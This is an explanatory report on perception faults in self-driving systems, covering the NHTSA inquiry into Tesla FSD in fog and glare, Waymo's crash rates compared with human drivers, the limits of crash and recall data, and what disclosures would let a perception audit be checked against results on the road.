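### Tesla's system in fog and glare

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that a person must supervise. NHTSA describes it as relying "exclusively on vision-based cameras" (quoted in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*). The agency opened an inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, and upgraded it in March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes (CBT News), and the inquiry covered about 3.2 million vehicles (Electrek, *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*). NHTSA's opening summary lists one death (NHTSA, 2026).

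The inquiry focuses on the part of FSD that should detect when fog, glare or dust has degraded the cameras' view and warn the driver in time. NHTSA suspects that it may fail to do so. In July the agency was still requesting data from Tesla (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026), so this cause has not been established.

NHTSA also investigated 695,000 Teslas over unexpected braking. It closed the inquiry in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). If perception errors caused some of the braking, those braking events were false alarms that changed how the cars drove but caused little demonstrated harm.

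### Which faults a synthetic image could have exposed

None of these accounts lists a spurious cue learned by a network as a cause. But they mostly describe what the software did and seldom explain why a network gave a particular output, so a learned cue could have contributed without anyone recording it.

The last two columns of the table are inferences from the accounts above, not results of tests:

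| Case | Likely cause | Could an optimised image have exposed it? | Could a generated or edited scene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | classification, tracking, prediction | unlikely | probably, as a sequence |
| Towed pickup | prediction | no | only if someone thought of it |
| Utility pole | low perception score, gap in the map | possibly | probably |
| School buses | prediction, planning | no | only in an online test |
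| Freeway closures | recognition, priorities or both | unlikely | the recognition part |
| Tesla in poor visibility | degraded sensing, missing or late warning | unlikely | probably |

In the Tempe case, an auditor could have generated images of the same woman and bicycle with and without a crosswalk and compared the labels. One pair might have been enough to show that the crosswalk mattered. The tracking resets would have appeared only in a sequence of images run through the full software.

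Optimisation seems most promising for the pole case, because the fault involved a damage score. An auditor with access to the network could search for images that minimise this score while a second model checks that a solid pole is still visible, much as Augustin and colleagues did for false alarms. The search would not have found the gap in the map.

For the freeway closures, an auditor could generate the same closed lane with signs only, with cones only, and with cones and work vehicles. If the network recognised the closure only when work vehicles were present, it would probably miss an empty closed lane. This is a hypothesis, and testing it would require access to Waymo's software.

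Fog is easy to add to a scene, and the correct response is clearly to warn the driver. Optimised images would probably help less here, because people in the survey by Casper and colleagues couldn't identify any fault whose trigger changed the style of the whole image. Glare is harder to generate than fog because part of it arises inside the camera, so an auditor would have to compare generated glare with recordings from the same model of camera.

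The road record is biased against audits in that it leaves out faults that developers found and repaired before release. The crashes and recalls it includes are the ones that testing didn't prevent, so they can't show how many faults synthetic images would find in an untested system.

### Current crash rates

Waymo's analysis covers 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver, through June 2026. It compares Waymo's crashes with those expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

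| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo cars were in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was about one per 39 million miles, but with so few crashes, the 95% interval is wide, from one per 19 million miles to one per 96 million.

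The percentages depend heavily on the human crash rates. Waymo's injury-crash rate varies fairly little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

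An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a later period and exclude crashes without injuries, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

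These rates apply to the places where Waymo drives, which analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say are only pre-mapped urban roads. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, so it can't be used to judge Waymo's freeway driving.

The NHTSA inquiry's figures of nine crashes and 3.2 million vehicles aren't enough to calculate a comparable rate for FSD in poor visibility. That would also require the distance those vehicles drove in fog or glare with the system switched on.

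### Why crash and recall data rarely isolate perception

In all six of Waymo's recall reports to NHTSA from February 2024 to July 2026, the field for the cause of the defect is empty or marked "NR", for "not reported". The descriptions of the defects give some clues, but they don't always show whether perception failed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo attributes them to the way the system detected the object "or" the way it responded, so a reader can't tell how many were perception failures.

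Crash counts are even less specific. Waymo's figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault, so a car that another driver hits from behind counts the same as one that fails to detect a cyclist. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Many of these may have had nothing to do with perception.

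Most perception errors cause no crash. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who then waits at the kerb, the error won't appear in crash reports. An audit that correctly predicted thousands of such misses would have almost no public evidence to support it.

Waymo's freeway reports also don't give the number of miles driven or closures encountered. They describe 13 events over 38 days in April and May, and 11 over 40 days in October and November. The event rate may have fallen substantially if the cars drove many more freeway miles in autumn, or risen if they encountered fewer closures, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the June update helped.

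Changes to the reporting rules can also create false trends. Waymo (2025) notes that NHTSA amended its crash-reporting order effective June 2025, so a rise or fall in reports after that date may not reflect a change in driving. Reporting may also be incomplete. Electrek reports that NHTSA is concerned Tesla may be under-reporting crashes in poor visibility.

Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes are too few to settle the crosswalk question, even with perfect reports. If five of the seven happened away from a crosswalk, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run share would run from 29% to 96%. An auditor would also need to know how many pedestrians the cars met at crosswalks and away from them.

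### What disclosure would let an audit be checked

To check an audit against the road, an outsider would need:

1. The audit's predictions from before release, including the software version, the detection threshold and the expected miss rate in each condition.
2. The number of encounters in each condition after release.
3. Perception errors that didn't lead to a crash.
4. For every crash or serious traffic violation, the output of each sensor and software module over the preceding seconds.
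5. The faults that the developer found and repaired before release, since the road record leaves these out.

The third item would be the most useful because errors are much more common than crashes. A company could find many of these errors by replaying its recordings. If a car detects a pedestrian at 15 metres, the recording can show whether that person was already in view at 40. Replays would miss anyone no sensor detected, so people would also have to label a random sample of the recordings.

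Suppose an audit predicts that a detector misses 1% of pedestrians on crosswalks and 6% elsewhere. In 1,000 encounters of each kind, the company would expect about 10 misses on crosswalks and 60 elsewhere. If it observed those numbers, the true miss rate elsewhere would probably be between 3 and 12 times the rate on crosswalks, which is enough to confirm that the fault is real and roughly as large as predicted.

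At the exposure assumed in the earlier examples, a fleet would have to drive 250,000 kilometres to record 1,000 encounters away from a crosswalk. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, so at that pace it could collect them in less than a day, though checking the recordings would take much longer.

Companies may not want to publish a list of their detectors' weaknesses, but they could give the predictions to a regulator before release and later publish how they compared with results on the road. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing a developmental system on public roads and evaluate these reports continuously, according to a letter from NHTSA (2020). California has since strengthened its criteria for safety readiness and broadened its data reporting, according to California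 DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Either kind of filing could include an audit's predictions for each condition and a date for comparing them with results on the road.
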